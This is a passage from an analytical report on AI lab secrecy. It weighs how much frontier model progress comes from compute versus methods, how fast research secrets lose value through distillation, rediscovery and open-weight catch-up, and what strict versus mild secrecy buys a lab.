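log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for lucky guesses. The compute term means that a model scoring 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. The period effect measures shared progress, meaning how much all developers gained over time at the same compute. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, measures how much better one company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is specific to each model.

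Dividing an effect by 0.79, and raising ten to the power of the result, converts it into a compute factor. Shared progress meant that a developer using the methods of early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times the compute to match a score from late 2024, so efficiency grew roughly 3.5-fold a year. Developers differed far more, with some up to 61 times as efficient as others. Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjustment for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

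Yet these factors mattered little at the frontier. The best model was Meta's Llama 2 70B at the start of the data and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end. Compute accounts for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's, which the researchers summarise as 80 to 90%. Estimated training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, so a factor of 7.5 is small by comparison. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Scale contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

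Methods mattered much more in small models. Among major developers, the compute used for the smallest model to score 15% fell fifty-fold over the period, and shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to the fall. The pattern was the same on a mathematics test, with somewhat larger gains from methods. If these results still hold, a lab that competes by having the best model has less to fear from a leaked method than one that competes on price.

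The developer effect is a poor measure of secrecy, though. It also reflects good data, skilled engineers and the use of a stronger model as a teacher, and a company that published everything would still show an effect if nobody copied it. The estimates are also least certain for the labs that guard their methods most closely. The coefficients imply that OpenAI was about ten times as efficient as small developers and Anthropic about nine times, but the margins of error are wide enough to include no advantage at all. Because the equation gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period, the benefit of a secret that a lab discovered halfway through would be counted partly in the remainder.

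The compute figures are a further problem, because closed labs rarely publish theirs. For sixteen models, Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates that they call very uncertain. They repeated the analysis without those models and again found scale to be the largest contributor. This check is less reassuring than it looks, because it probably overstates the compute of its top model, DeepSeek-V3. They list V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ operations, about sixteen times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, the model built on it. The likely reason is that their formula multiplies the size of the training data by the number of parameters (the individual weights), but V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one piece of text. With Epoch AI's lower figure, scale's contribution to the improvement over Llama 2 would fall from 1.5 to about 0.55 in log-odds, and the difference would be attributed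 to methods.

### Kaplan's figures

The data in this study end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, including o1, for lack of figures on the compute such models use while answering. With those ten included, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become central to the field.

In December 2026, however, Kaplan wrote from inside a lab that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan even thought it possible that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

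The comparison that best supports him comes from the same account. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining loss, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an Anthropic index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss but scores 137. The model at the top of Mertens and colleagues' data soon fell behind one with a weaker base and much more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so part of o3's gain came from chips, but pretraining scale cannot explain the gain.

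The 10²⁶ figure calls for some caution. It covers only "most" models, and the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest Claude models could have used more. Anthropic was also making a policy argument. California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models their AI safety laws cover, and since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. However, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers. Labs normally hide their training compute from competitors, and he accepted that disclosing it had a competitive downside, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

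### Training compute and experiment compute

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Mertens and colleagues compared many developers' models up to early 2025 and asked how much of each model's score came from its own training compute. Kaplan was describing later years, mostly at one company, after reinforcement learning had become a major source of improvement. Methods could easily have mattered less in the earlier period than in the later one.

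McCandlish said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude models. If they also overestimated OpenAI's, the regression attributes to scale some gains that came from methods. The study estimates that GPT-4.5 took 10²⁷·⁶ operations, forty times the level that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. If the true figure were a tenth of that, scale's contribution would drop from 2.9 to about 2.1. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure because the company keeps it secret.

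Other estimates also give methods more weight than the regression does. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on one scale, found efficiency gains that were faster than, but broadly consistent with, those in earlier work. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an American nonprofit. It calculates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 3 in older research.

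One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for weak methods. Later models could beat them with less compute because the two were inefficient. The objection seems a fair criticism of the 60× figure. It also implies that a stolen method would be most useful to rivals that have a great many chips but lack the best methods.

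Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. The regression leaves out most of this, because it counts the compute that went into a finished model but not the compute the lab used to find out how to train it.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes a simple model of the link. Let A be the factor by which better methods multiply training compute, and E the experiment compute. The model then assumes

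dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which methods improve. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β, which is above zero, makes each proportional gain harder than the last. A can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if E grows too, and A's growth rate then settles at λ/β times E's. If experiment compute stops growing, progress in methods slows. On these assumptions, Kaplan can be right that methods produced most of the recent gains even if compute determines which labs find those methods.

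Finding a training method can cost far more than using it. A lab may spend billions of dollars on experiments to find a method that works in a run below 10²⁶ operations. A rival that could not have afforded the experiments may be able to afford the run. In that case, the need for compute is a stronger barrier to rediscovering the method than to using a stolen copy, so the lab has more reason to pay for protection than the comparison with uranium suggests.

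### Do labs have secrets worth stealing?

People who know the labs well disagree about this. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, doubts that labs have much valuable secret knowledge. He is an AI safety researcher outside the labs who talks to their staff regularly, and he argues that open-weight models are only a little behind closed ones even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He estimates that inside access is worth about two and a half months of advance knowledge. But his estimate covers information useful for making AI safe, so it is weak evidence of what a competitor would gain.

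One commenter had the impression that labs had kept many trade secrets from public research, and that far more secrets passed between labs than from labs to open projects. The commenter could not reconcile this with the small gap, and suggested that distillation may hide the difference, that the open models may be worse than they look, or that the secrets may not matter much. Buck concedes in a note that distillation makes open developers' methods look better than they are, which weakens his main piece of evidence.

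The labs' behaviour suggests that they agree with the commenter. Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment because it might speed up competitors, which would be a strange precaution if only chips mattered. But a company can overrate its own secrets, and it loses very little by withholding a paragraph.

### Techniques that need scale

The calculation with the leaked methods assumed that a technique helps a small run as much as a large one, but many techniques are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the amount of training compute. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with numbers he says he made up. Mixture of experts, the design that lets V3 use only a fraction of its parameters at a time, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

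Suppose the gain rises smoothly between those points. A lab training at 10²⁵ operations gets the full factor of 4, and a rival at 10²⁴ gets about 3.1. If only the lab has the technique, its tenfold advantage in compute becomes a fortyfold advantage in effective compute. If the rival steals the technique, the ratio falls to about thirteen. The theft is well worth it for the rival, but the lab is still further ahead than before either had the technique. If the technique had given both sides a factor of 4, the theft would have brought the ratio back to ten.

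Real techniques vary widely in this respect. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer brought a training gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, while multi-query attention, a later change to the transformer, brought almost no gain. In small tests, some techniques that depend on compute did nothing or made the model worse. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the networks it replaced keeps growing with scale.

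*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* also discusses a mistake that took years to notice. Until 2022, developers trained models that were too large for the amount of data they used. The mistake probably lasted so long partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge. A developer with small runs would have had trouble finding the error, and might have gained too little from a leaked correction to bother using it.

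Scale dependence thus makes a leak less damaging to the lab with more compute, because rivals with less compute gain less from the technique and struggle to tell from their own tests that it is good. The protection is weaker against rivals of similar size, which a leading lab worries about most. It also fades over time, since a rival that reaches 10²⁵ operations two years later will get the full benefit then.

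### Closing a tenfold gap

*Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that better methods probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The argument depends on whether each source of efficiency helps the poorer lab more than the richer one, because equal gains would leave the gap at tenfold.

Richer labs have advantages over poorer ones in inventing better methods, because they can run more experiments, benefit more from techniques that work best at large scale, and pay more for researchers. Epoch AI notes that transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from compute) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Scarcity does push poorer labs towards risky ideas that might save a great deal of compute, while a lab with enormous training runs has more to lose from a failed gamble and may prefer proven methods.

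Labs can also copy each other's methods. A rich lab reads what poorer ones publish, and can copy an open model's methods more easily than an open developer can copy a closed model's. A rival that understood a new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, and if that took three months, the leader would have three more months to improve. Copying also hasn't spared MiniMax and Z.ai the cost of experiments.

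Epoch AI considers distillation, the last of the three, the most effective. It guesses that distillation could narrow the gap several-fold without closing it. A lab can limit distillation by restricting who uses its model, which is separate from hiding how it trained the model.

Epoch AI describes its evidence as limited and says a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change the answer. Its argument is also about which company leads, and a company that only wants to match last year's best model needs much less compute than the leader did, because methods improve every year. A lab that earns money only from the newest model can tolerate this, but a tenfold advantage in chips is less reassuring to a lab that still earns revenue from older models or fears misuse of any model above a certain level of capability.

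### What compute adds to the bill

When a lab keeps the results of large, expensive experiments secret, including the failures, other labs have to pay to run the same experiments to learn the same things. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final training runs. If a tenth of that work repeated what another lab already knew, OpenAI wasted about $450 million that year. The tenth is hypothetical, since only someone with access to several labs' records could measure the overlap.

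This waste is part of the exclusion loss that labs impose on one another, and no lab can avoid it by being the only one to publish. In this respect, expensive experiments increase the loss from secrecy across the industry much more than the loss any one lab suffers from its own secrecy. Cryptographers had a smaller version of this problem because duplicating an idea took only time and paper.

The scarcity of compute also reduces what a lab would gain by publishing. Anyone with the right expertise could look for weaknesses in the design of DES. Few outsiders can try a new training method at 10²⁵ operations and report whether it works, and most of those who can are competitors. A lab that withholds a method therefore gives up less free testing than IBM did when it withheld the reasons for its design of DES.

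That holds for methods whose value appears only at scale. Others were developed with very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute used to develop techniques in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step of the transformer by moving less data inside the chip, took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations to develop, which a single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do in about eighteen days. RMSNorm, a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside a network within a useful range, took less than a quarter as many.

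Outsiders could develop such improvements because the transformer was public. A lab that hides a new network design shuts out people who might have found its equivalent of FlashAttention and would have had enough chips to do so. The study may understate the usual cost of an innovation because it covers only techniques that developers chose to disclose, and the most expensive discoveries could be among those they kept secret.

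The need for compute also makes strict isolation difficult. A lab that wanted to isolate its research would have to enclose both the chips that run its experiments and those for its final training run. It would also have to either stop renting capacity from cloud companies or trust their staff. Groves had to guard huge plants too, but few of his scientists worked in them, while a frontier lab's researchers use the machines every day.

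A lab also cannot hide that the machines exist. Epoch AI reports that America's data-centre construction is larger than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme was at its peak, and that frontier labs will soon have sites costing tens of billions of dollars each, with millions of chips. Sites of that size need power lines and building permits, and rivals can estimate their computing power. Rivals learn much less about how a lab divides up that power. Outsiders knew roughly how much Anthropic was spending on chips but, according to McCandlish, still overestimated the compute behind its models.

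Better methods may make concealment easier for everyone. Some proposals for international control of AI would let developers share their algorithms openly, on the assumption that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use them. The forum writer backslashN saw Anthropic's 10²⁶ figure as a problem for such plans, because a covert project would need fewer chips than their designers assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that the new methods of 2026 cut the requirement to about a third, which might bring a model like Claude Fable 5 down from 3 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁶. At the speed assumed earlier, a covert project would then have to house about 32,000 H100s instead of 96,000.

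## How long does an AI research secret stay valuable?

The designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis about sixteen years before outsiders used it against a similar cipher. AI labs lose their leads much sooner. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's reasoning model o1, lasted a little over three months.

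A model's lead on an index doesn't show how long the methods behind it will give the lab an advantage over its rivals. A method can stay secret long after a rival has matched the model, or leak while the model is still ahead. The lab has to guard a method for as long as it provides an advantage, and gains nothing by guarding it afterwards.

### How a secret loses its value

Labs read the same papers and face the same problems, so rivals may find a lab's insight on their own at about the same time, as three research groups did when they measured the neutrons from fission in spring 1939. Rivals may also get the insight through theft, gossip or hiring someone who learned it at a previous job.

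Selling access to a model reveals more. Anyone can time its answers, and a faster model probably has fewer parameters. Epoch AI used response speed to guess that OpenAI's "mini" models are several times smaller than the models they came from. Other researchers compare the words and phrases that different models overuse. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek trained first on text from OpenAI's models and later on text from Google's Gemini, though Epoch AI is unsure how reliable the technique is.

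A secret can also become worthless without anyone learning it, if somebody finds a better method. Vetting and locked-down computers make theft and gossip harder, but they cannot stop outsiders from rediscovering a method or finding a better one. If most AI secrets lose their value in these ways, a lab gets little for its spending on security.

### Why news is a leak

A lab that announces a result tells its rivals that the result is possible, even if it withholds the method. Suppose a company has ten ideas for making a model reason better, and a proper test of each costs $50 million. If exactly one idea works and the company tests them in random order, it will spend $275 million on average to find it. The company may never start, because it doesn't know whether any of the ideas will work. A rival's success removes that doubt. If the rival's product also shows which idea worked, the company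 needs to spend only $50 million.

Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier Roger Bannister broke in 1954. The best-documented example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind showed the program at a prediction contest in late 2020 and at first disclosed only an outline of the design. Outsiders knew that it compared related proteins, used attention (the central mechanism of the transformer) and predicted the shape in one continuous process, but they did not know the detailed design, the formulas that scored its errors during training or its other training innovations.

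Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and by Epoch AI's estimate it used about half as much training compute. Both teams published their papers on 15 July 2021. The outline was therefore enough to reproduce most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The withheld details probably explain part of the ten-point gap, and the difference in compute may explain some of the rest.

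Reasoning models spread in the same way. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and several labs had their own reasoning models within months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 came 130 days after the first closed model to reach its score. Epoch AI heard a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the idea about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If that is true, Anthropic was probably already working on something similar. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its head start was longer than the public dates suggest.

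Reproducing an idea is easier than getting the full benefit from it. The forum writer nostalgebraist compared each lab's best scores on Epoch AI's index in a later post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate also doubled, but only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code. nostalgebraist asks whether it could instead have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic seeing the gain about a year after OpenAI.

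The data are sparse, and both explanations could be partly right. But if nostalgebraist is right, the basic idea of a reasoning model gave an advantage over Anthropic for weeks, while the skill of training one well gave an advantage for about a year. That difference would fit the history of the atomic bomb, where stolen documents did not include the tacit knowledge needed to use them.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

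The most regular measurements of how quickly developers catch up compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average, or about 7 points on its index. Its next estimate, in May 2026, put the gap at four months and 8 points.

The newest figure comes from Raschka, who looked up, for each open-weight release, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It still led the open-weight models on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release. The lag grows every day until a new open-weight model arrives, so two correct measurements taken a month apart can differ by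 a month.

The choice of test makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag for open models of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some of open models' apparent progress in catching up may therefore come from training towards well-known tests.

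Estimates of how far a model lags can vary with the test used. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, which matches the time since OpenAI released GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using other tests, says that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek's V3 that December, seven months after GPT-4o came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* rates V3 as equal only to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old by then. In the podcast *Open models recap*, with Lambert, Florian Brand complains that each side picks the benchmarks that suit it, so one can place a new open model at the frontier while the other places it a year behind.

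### Why the lag is not the life of the secret

Suppose a lab finds a method and uses it privately for a year before selling a model built with it. Rivals need another month to work out the method, and then three months to train and release a model of their own. Two different periods follow from these numbers:

sole use of the method = private use + time to learn it = 12 + 1 = 13 months

capability lag = time to learn it + time to train and release = 1 + 3 = 4 months

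The lag matches Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, and the three-month training time is an example Epoch AI uses. The year of private use is invented, but long private use does happen. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research. Some of its methods may have been nearly two years old before any customer used them.

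In this example, if the lab published everything on the day of release, most of the capability lag would remain because rivals would still have to train a model. Secrecy after the release gains the lab one month, while publishing on the day of discovery would give up the whole year, so secrecy is worth far more before the release.

The lag also reflects differences in compute, so it shrinks when a company that was short of chips gets more, even if no secret has leaked. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, said on the podcast in July 2026 that Chinese labs had gained a lot of compute over the previous six to nine months through smuggled chips and data centres abroad. He and Brand also thought that Chinese companies had started to buy more training data from outside suppliers, which could improve their models without any knowledge of an American lab's methods.

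Catching up may also be easier than leading. Lambert recalled a Moonshot engineer telling him that it helps to only have to catch up with the frontier, rather than push it forward. A follower can skip much of what the leader tried without success. A short lag is therefore weak evidence of a leak, since news of what works may be enough for a follower to catch up quickly.

### How quickly the compute requirement falls

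Another way to estimate shelf life is to measure how quickly researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the older estimate, that the compute needed halves about every eight months. The uncertainty range is 5 to 14 months, and the data cover only pretraining.

MIRI's much higher estimate, from December 2025, also covers post-training. For each of several levels on an index of benchmark scores, the author tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach that level and measured how fast it fell. In a weighted average of the levels, it fell by a factor of nearly 60 a year, halving every two months. At the median level, it fell by a factor of 16 a year, halving every 2.9 months.

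When the author removed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which a critic had said drove this result, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic conceded the point. The average still depends heavily on the weighting, because the factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to almost 30,000. The data also leave out closed models with no reliable compute figure. If o1 reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, the true fall from that level was less steep. The author forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true factor lay between 2 and 200.

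OpenAI has given a similar figure, saying that the cost of a given level of intelligence fell about fortyfold a year. But cost can fall for reasons other than better training, such as cheaper chips or more efficient ways of running a finished model.

These rates give a rough shelf life for a secret that other methods can replace. If an insight cuts the compute requirement by a factor g, and general progress cuts it by a factor r each year, rivals without the insight will make up the difference in

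ln g ÷ ln r years

An insight that cuts the compute requirement to a quarter would give an advantage for about 15 months if efficiency improved at the older rate of threefold a year, six months at 16-fold, and four months at 60-fold.

The formula underestimates how long a method stays valuable if it combines well with later ones. A rival might use every new public technique and still need four times the compute of a lab that has the same techniques plus the secret one. Google published the transformer in 2017, and nothing has replaced it in most language models. If Google had kept it secret, the length of its advantage would have depended on how soon someone else thought of it. MIRI's rates also include gains from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. This reduces the training compute the developer needs to reach a given capability, but doesn't reveal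 how the stronger model was built.

### Distillation

Distillation makes a secret method less valuable without revealing it, because a competitor can then sell some of the same capability. Strictly, the term means training a small model on the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next piece of text. Outsiders can rarely see those probabilities, so companies use the word more loosely for training on a rival's finished answers. A company sends many problems to the stronger model, saves the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company learns almost nothing about the stronger model's network design, how its developer chose the training data or which behaviour it rewarded.

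Distilling a model doesn't take much text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (the short pieces models divide text into), to distill R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI roughly estimates, based on Anthropic's accusation against MiniMax, that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

DeepSeek's results also show that distilled models lose more of the original's performance in science than in mathematics. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test called MATH and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters, close to the 37 billion that R1 uses at a time, scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science, where guessing would earn about 25%. Small distilled models tend to do worse on questions that require a lot of remembered knowledge, so a company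 that tests its copy only on mathematics will overestimate how much it has copied.

Lambert has pointed out that a model that can reason in many settings usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. A company that distils still has to build the practice tasks and run this training itself. It also cannot distil an unreleased model.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In July 2026 Lambert said that many claims about distillation are bad, and he and Brand attributed the strength of Chinese models largely to other factors, including chips, data, research teams of two or three hundred people who concentrate on one model, and the small number of users those companies have to serve. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but it gives no evidence for them.

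The accusations and these explanations could both be true. Distillation on the scale that Anthropic alleges could noticeably improve a model's post-training, but the company doing it would still need its own chips and engineers. To limit distillation, a lab has to monitor its customers or keep its best models off the market, and either can reduce its sales.

### Does faster progress shorten shelf life?

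If new methods arrive faster, they should replace old ones sooner. The loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026 seems to show such an acceleration. It covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training. In a study for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

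At the new rate, OpenAI's loss falls as much in three months as it used to fall in 21. If a rival learned a method today and spent three months training with it, OpenAI would be much further ahead by then, and the method might already be out of date.

However, the break in the record may reflect a backlog of older research rather than faster discovery at OpenAI. The forum writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with a lot of unused compute to draw on. Mowshowitz gives a compatible account, in which pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's progress came mostly from post-training and reasoning. If this is right, the steep line shows old insights reaching finished models together, and some of them would have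 stayed both private and valuable for a long time.

The break may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a METR research note of 5 December, which reports no matching break in broader measures of capability in 2026. METR tentatively explains the mismatch by differences in how well models use longer answers.

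Loss also doesn't measure the effects of anything done after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Newer models still scored higher, and their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. So whatever happened to OpenAI's pretraining secrets in 2026, the record would not show a large share of its other secrets.

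An earlier acceleration is better established. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. Leads at the top became shorter after GPT-4, but more companies were competing by then, which could explain the change even if secrets stayed valuable for just as long. The lag of open-weight models did not shrink between the October 2025 and May 2026 estimates.

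If the lag stays the same while progress speeds up, each month of it is worth more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by 4.4 months in the length of software tasks they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time were halved with the same lag, they could handle tasks three times as long. Training runs take months however fast ideas arrive, so faster progress could make a secret more valuable while it lasts, even if it lasts for less time.

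### Cheaper to keep, or less worth keeping?

When secrets lose their value quickly, a lab has fewer to guard at once. A lab that makes ten important discoveries a year, each useful for six months, has about five to protect at any time. If each stayed useful for four years, it would have forty. The lab can also publish its old methods sooner, so it goes without outside criticism and scientific credit only for a while. This further reduces the drawbacks of not publishing, which are small to begin with.

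Guards, vetting and separate buildings cost nearly the same for five secrets as for forty. An isolated facility that takes years to build opens too late to protect anything the lab knows today, so only future discoveries can justify its cost. Because new discoveries keep replacing old ones, the lab has to maintain this security indefinitely.

A short shelf life weakens the case for compartments most, because they delay the lab's own use of an insight. If internal rules hold up a discovery for a month and it is useful for only six, the lab loses a sixth of its advantage. The same delay would have taken up about half a percent of IBM's sixteen-year advantage. To make up for the delay, the compartment would have to keep rivals from the insight for at least an extra month. It can do that only by preventing a leak, since it doesn't slow a rival who is about to make the same discovery independently.

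A lead of a few months can still be worth a great deal of money. Lambert thinks that in software engineering, where companies pay heavily for AI, being a couple of months behind could matter very much. That is a good reason for a lab to keep a method secret until the product is on sale, since doing so has few drawbacks and gives the lab the longest period of sole use. It is a much weaker reason to restrict what the lab's own researchers may tell one another. The short shelf life of most training methods therefore favors mild secrecy over strict secrecy.

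The case for strict protection is stronger for insights that leave no trace in the product, combine with later advances and are hard to find without very large experiments, though a lab may struggle to recognise them in advance. Other advantages last without much secrecy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs will pull ahead in one area where they may be able to train models directly on their users' feedback. A competitor that learned the method would still need the users to provide that feedback.

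## Does learning by experiment make AI research easier to do in secret?

AI researchers have little theory for predicting which changes will improve a model. Scaling laws can predict how much a design will gain from a larger training run, but researchers found those formulas by fitting curves to past runs, and the formulas don't predict whether a new design will beat the old one. Some discoveries look almost arbitrary. In 2022 researchers reported that language models solved more reasoning problems if the prompt included "let's think step by step", an effect nobody had derived from the mathematics of the network.

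A lab that learns by experiment builds up recipes, habits and records of what failed, and some of these leak much more easily than others. The lab can also test many of its ideas directly, so it may need outside critics less than GCHQ did when the agency was unsure whether its new cipher was secure.

### An idea and a pipeline

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge how exposed an insight is by its size, how many people need access to it, the medium that holds it and how much of it outsiders can observe. They also consider how easily the insight transfers to other models, machines and tasks, because a more transferable insight is more attractive to thieves.

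Attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, is about as exposed as an insight can be. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens around it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In the sentence "Anna dropped the glass because it was wet", a trained network can give "glass" a large weight when it processes "it". The calculation fits on one line:

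output = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax is a standard function that turns scores into weights. A specialist who hears this description can write a basic version in a few lines of code.

A complete training pipeline is much harder to pass on. It contains tens of thousands of lines of code that clean the data, divide the work among thousands of chips, save progress and restart the run after a failure. A thief has to copy files, and the code is written for the lab's own machines and data. It also leaves out much of what the engineers know. For example, pipelines commonly use gradient clipping, which limits how far a single batch of examples can change the weights, so that one bad batch doesn't ruin the run. Stolen code would contain the limit, but probably not how the engineers chose it or what they do when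 a run goes wrong anyway.

The table applies the five properties to both, and to the result of a failed experiment.

| Property | Attention | Training pipeline | Failed experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few sentences | Tens of thousands of lines | Often one sentence |
| Access | Most people who build or adapt the model | Training engineers, few of whom know all of it | The team that ran the test |
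| Medium | Memory, conversation, code | Code, settings, documents, working habits | Memory, logs, messages |
| Observability | Low from answers alone | Low | None, because the idea never reaches a product |
| Transferability | High; it works for text and for proteins | Limited by the lab's machines and data | Uncertain; the idea might work at another scale |
| Protection from tacit knowledge | Little | Strong | Little |

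Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an insight. Six of these, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing out an engineer in conversation, are additions to an earlier list of ways to steal model weights. A spy could learn the idea of attention by either of these two methods, but could not copy a pipeline that way.

Many insights combine a short idea with a lot of practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the lab rewards the language model for answers that the second model scores highly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival that got the technique before it was published could have improved every later model it trained. But the rival would still have had to collect the comparisons and learn to keep the training stable. Reasoning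 models may have spread in the same way, if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic needed about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit from them.

Strict secrecy therefore protects a pipeline least, because a pipeline is already hard to use elsewhere. Secrecy would be more valuable for an idea that can be stated briefly, but such ideas are also the hardest to keep secret.

### What failed experiments are worth

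DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this left out earlier research and ablations (tests that remove or change one component to see whether it matters). Analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware also served other models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with Denain and Wu's finding that final runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. Much of the research before a final run consists of failures.

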